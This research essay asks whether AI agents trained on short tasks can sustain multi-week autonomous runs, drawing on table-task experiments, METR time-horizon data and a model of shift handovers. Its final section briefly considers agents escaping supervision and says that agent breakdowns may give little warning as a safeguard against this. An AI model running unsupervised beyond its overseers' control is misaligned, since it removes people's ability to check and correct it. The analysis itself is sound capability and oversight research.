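According to the general-skills view, obstacles that appear late in a run consist of familiar parts. For example, a full disk produces an error message, and an agent that learned in two-hour episodes to read error messages, find causes and test repairs can use the same skills on day 10. If so, developers should spend their money on variety rather than length. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* comes close to this view, although Mechanize sells training environments and would profit if developers agreed. It estimates that reinforcement learning on the scale of today's largest pretraining runs would need about 10,000 years of tasks, measured in the time people would take to do them. That is enough for about 44 million two-hour tasks but only about 174,000 three-week tasks.

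According to the late-practice view, an agent has to practise in the conditions of a long run. It may know how to clear a disk but never think to check one, because checking never helped in training. It may also fail to use a skill it has when the problem appears among old files and notes. KellyBench leans toward this view, suggesting that agents struggle because they train in static environments.

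On the short-shifts view, no agent has to cope with a long run, because the harness can divide a three-week run into two-hour shifts. Each shift starts from notes, ends with a check and can be repeated if the check fails. Durable execution and CORAL's self-chosen resets both apply parts of this idea.

### A model that managed four steps but not sixteen

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how agents trained on short tasks perform on longer ones. The agents processed tables through a fixed chain of operations, such as sorting the rows and then selecting columns. At each step the agent saw every table produced so far and two suggested operations, only one of which was possible at that point. If the agent tried the other, the system rejected the call, which did no damage but counted toward a limit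 of two calls per required step.

The table shows how many of 20 tasks a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Tasks as long as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

A constant risk of failure per step doesn't explain the drop in the middle row. Even if the agent's true success rate on four steps were only 86 percent, which would make a perfect score on 20 tasks quite lucky, it would still complete four such stretches in a row 55 percent of the time.

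The agent's own earlier mistakes don't explain it either. When Nie and colleagues placed the agent in correct intermediate states, it chose correctly after the fourth step 69 percent of the time in 8-step tasks and 50 percent in 16-step tasks. The latter is about the rate expected from guessing between the two operations.

With two options and two calls per step, the agent could have guessed and still finished every task within the budget if it had learned to try the other option after each rejection. This is about the simplest repair there is, but the agent learned by imitating correct actions, so its training included no rejections. Its short episodes therefore didn't teach repair, which the general-skills view depends on them doing.

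When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of all tables except those needed for the next operation, the same agent completed all 20 of the 8-step tasks and 18 of the 16-step tasks. It had evidently learned to choose operations but couldn't do so with many old tables in view. The amount of text was not the main problem, since adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step tasks more than quadrupled the prompt's length but reduced successes only from eight to seven.

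Part of the improvement came from a hint, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which tables to show. Telling the agent which tables were relevant, while leaving every table visible, raised its success on 16-step tasks from zero to seven of 20. Also hiding the irrelevant tables raised it to 19. A simpler rule, which showed only the two newest tables and didn't use the answer, left the score at zero.

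These results favour the late-practice view if "late" is defined by what the agent sees rather than by how many hours have passed. All these tasks are short, so the sixteenth step is late only because the agent has never seen so many old tables before.

### How much of a long demonstration to imitate

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* directly varied how much practice models got on the later steps of tasks. It trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same command-line demonstrations, truncated at different token counts, and then gave each model eight attempts at every test task. A recovery is a successful attempt in which the agent fixed something that had gone wrong.

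| Demonstrations cut at | Successful attempts | Recoveries | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 78 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8K tokens | 97 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12K tokens | 111 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16K tokens | 110 | 83 | 51 hours |

Models trained on only the beginnings of demonstrations gave up early. Training on more of each demonstration helped up to 12K tokens. At 16K, the average length of successful attempts rose from 10.8 to 12.7 turns, and the number of tasks solved at least once fell by three. At every length, about three quarters of successes involved recovering from an error, so longer demonstrations seem to have improved the agents in general rather than their ability to recover in particular.

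The paper attributes the limit to a trade-off. Short demonstrations leave out what to do later, but the later parts vary so much that a model needs many examples to learn from them. The researchers therefore trained first on beginnings of 8K or less, and then only on those later parts to which the model already assigned a high probability. This raised the number of successful attempts at 16K from 110 to 126. With half of the long demonstrations, the method still produced 122 successes and took 23 percent less training time.

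Choosing likely continuations worked well on this benchmark, but it could prepare a model poorly for rare problems. A model that had never seen a payment provider switch off its interface would assign a low probability to a demonstration of this, so the method might discard the demonstration.

### Whether larger models need the practice

Both experiments used small models and imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues also tested a model with 27 billion parameters that had no training on the table tasks. With every table in view, it completed 16 of 20 tasks that were 16 steps long. The system rejected at least one call in every run, but the model recovered, using 22.8 calls on average. A model with 8 billion parameters, also without training on these tasks, completed none. The two models come from different generations, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

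This supports the general-skills view for simple repairs. But Nie and colleagues never tested the larger model on longer table tasks after training it on short ones. They ran that kind of test only in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training on tasks of up to 24 actions, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at new tasks of that length and in five of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The longer tasks also involved different kinds of experiment, so the drop may not be due to length.

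Adding longer demonstrations didn't solve the problem. The model chose the demonstrated action 82 percent of the time, up from 70, but completed 27 of 90 attempts, down from 46. Late practice can evidently do harm, or at least fail to help, even when the agent appears to have learned from it.

Other results on whether skills carry over are mixed. Removing the resets between tasks hurt Muse Glimmer-30B much more than it hurt GPT-5.4. But in SWE-Milestone, even the strongest models did far worse when they had to build on their own code. Larger models therefore seem to cope better with a long history than with their own earlier mistakes.

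The largest models are also hard to use as evidence because their developers don't publish episode lengths. If GPT-5.4 works well in a long session, it may have carried over skills from short episodes, or OpenAI may have trained it in long sessions. These explanations support opposite views on whether skills carry over, and outsiders can't tell which is correct.

### What METR's time horizon measures

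People often cite METR's time horizon as evidence that agents can work for longer and longer. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, records how often an agent succeeds at each one, and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time an expert needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, and $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

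The first three rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

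In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR put the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. If the horizon had kept growing at that rate from Opus 4.6, released in February, it would have reached about 60 hours, or seven to eight working days, by early December. Extrapolating the interval for Opus 4.6 the same way gives a range of 26 to 330 hours.

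The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

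Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't make it harder for AI by the same amount at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

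METR measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, and this is the most important limit on using its results to judge carry-over. If Opus 4.6 works four times as fast as a human, it needs three hours for a task that takes a person 12, and Alibaba's training episodes are about that long. The time horizon can therefore rise even if no skill carries over from short episodes to longer runs, because the test runs may be no longer than the training episodes.

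METR's tasks also leave out most of what happens to the camera company. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or the people involved. Nothing suggests that staff leave or prices change while the agent works. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of the longer tasks are security puzzles and machine-learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train on, so gains on them may not extend to other work.

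*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, addresses some of these gaps. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The article also notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

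### Shorter horizons in real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

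The gap is so large partly because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose an agent's 50 percent horizon is 10 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 2 hours. Then suppose 15 percent of tasks at every length are impossible because of a missing password or a faulty grader. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. In the formula, $(t/h)^\beta$ must then be 1/16 instead of 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon falls from 2 hours to 24 minutes even though the agent's ability hasn't changed.

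METR (2026) acknowledges that getting better at very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80 percent horizon, because METR's curve has only two parameters.

OpenAI's other figures also suggest that many failures have little to do with length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. If the 12-minute horizon describes the same research work, halving the length of a task raises the odds of success by only about half. METR saw something similar with GPT-5, which always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

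An agent that fails at a task every time probably lacks a skill or some information, and neither more endurance nor a restart would help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. Agents can therefore fail at real work well before problems have built up over three weeks.

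### Runs that lasted days or weeks

Few published accounts of multi-day runs describe the task, the amount of human help and the failures. The most complete is Andon Labs' account of its 77-hour test of 15 online businesses, because the company allowed no human help and reported on every business. All 15 lost money. The company's café and vending machines are weaker evidence, since the account of the café covers only two weeks and staff regularly helped with the vending machines.

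Software runs look better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours, but not how many attempts failed. That number matters a great deal. If an agent succeeds at a day-long task 5 percent of the time and its developer makes 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

A developer who publishes only successes would then almost certainly have a successful run to publish. Such a run proves that the agent can get through a day's work without a fatal error, which nobody could have taken for granted in 2024. But it can't show how often the agent does so, which a company that depends on an agent for three weeks needs to know.

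Some impressive figures measure human working time or total spending rather than the length of a run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still directs the work. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them. Hundreds of short sessions could add up to that much even if none lasted overnight.

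The real businesses differ from the software runs in the kind of work as well as in length. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and the agent can undo a bad change, whereas an agent running a café has to deal with customers, suppliers and rent. The businesses may therefore have done poorly more because of the kind of work than the number of days, particularly since the agents lost money from the start.

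### The handover between shifts

METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. If three weeks of work could be split the same way into 252 separate two-hour tasks, the short-shifts view would be right almost by definition, but METR wouldn't count the job as long. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Doing such a task in short shifts depends on passing that knowledge from one shift to the next.

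Suppose each shift goes wrong with probability $f$, a check at the end detects a fault with probability $d$, and the harness repeats the shift until the check finds nothing wrong. The probability that a shift passes the check but contains a fault is

$$q = \frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}.$$

With $f = 0.1$, the chance of getting through 252 shifts without a hidden fault depends almost entirely on the check.

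| Faults the check detects | Hidden fault per accepted shift | Three weeks without a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Practically 0% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 97% |

Repeating failed shifts adds little work when an agent fails only about one in ten. A developer with an excellent check for failures could therefore get a reliable three-week run from such an agent without training it on long runs. Thorough software tests might come close to such a check.

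But the formula assumes that each fault exists when the check runs. On day 4, the note "refunds over $300: ask Dana" was correct, and any check would have accepted it. Dana left on day 9, and on day 15 the agent still followed the note. The harness could not have caught this problem by repeating any one shift. Similarly, each shift leaves two gigabytes of files on the disk and passes every test, but after ten days the backup fails. To prevent these failures, someone has to know in advance that the handover should include free disk space and the date on which the agent last confirmed Dana's role.

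Other studies support this. SlopCodeBench hands over an agent's files much as a shift system would, yet the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. In most of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, repeating a shift would not have been enough either, because the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

The form of the handover also matters. Nie and colleagues trained three small models on 16-step tasks with only the relevant tables visible. Each model completed all 50 new tasks under the same condition, but none when it could see every table. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way completed 49 of 50 with only the relevant tables visible and none with all of them. When the researchers forced a rejected call after the fourth step, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered in 49 of 50 runs with only the relevant tables and in none with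 all of them. A model trained with all tables visible recovered every time under both conditions. An agent trained only on tidy handovers may therefore fail when it receives a cluttered one, whereas training on cluttered handovers may prepare it for both. Training with all tables visible was less reliable at 1.7 billion parameters, where success with only the relevant tables ranged from 24 to 50 out of 50 across training runs.

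The short-shifts view works for jobs that someone can check and whose faults show up quickly. For other jobs, the agent has to decide at each handover what to write down, what to recheck and what might become a problem next week. It could learn this from practice on long runs, which shifts were supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the views imply for limits on autonomous AI

On the general-skills view, unfamiliar obstacles will only temporarily keep AI agents from working alone for long. Agents that get better at short tasks will also get better at handling surprises, without anyone having to foresee each one. The 27-billion-parameter model that recovered from its rejected calls without training is a small example. If this view is right, anyone who relies on agents breaking down after a few days, for instance as a safeguard against an agent that escapes supervision, would have little warning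 before agents could run for longer.

On the late-practice view, agents can perform very well for a day and still fail in the second week, and they will keep failing at whatever their training leaves out. But this limit would be easier to remove than the reader of Redwood's post feared. Seq-RL uses frozen histories to put an agent into late conditions within a short episode, and the benefit carried over from phone tasks to coding. KLong's long-run training also improved results on other benchmarks. The evidence so far fits this view best, because agents with the necessary skills repeatedly failed to use them in unfamiliar surroundings, and practice in such surroundings helped.

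If the short-shifts view is right, how long an agent can work depends more on the job than on the agent. Agents could maintain well-tested software for months but fail to run a café. Better tests, records and ways to undo mistakes would let them handle longer jobs without new training.

An experiment could help decide between the three. A developer could train one agent on ordinary two-hour tasks and another on two-hour episodes that begin late in a run, with nearly full disks and outdated notes. Both would then attempt a simulated three-week job that included obstacles new to both, such as an expiring licence or a supplier that goes out of business. If the agents did equally well, general skills would be enough. If the second agent handled the new obstacles better, practice with some late obstacles would prepare an agent for others. If it did better only with full disks and outdated notes,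 developers would have to include each obstacle in training separately. Running the first agent again with better notes and checks would show how much of the gap a harness can close.
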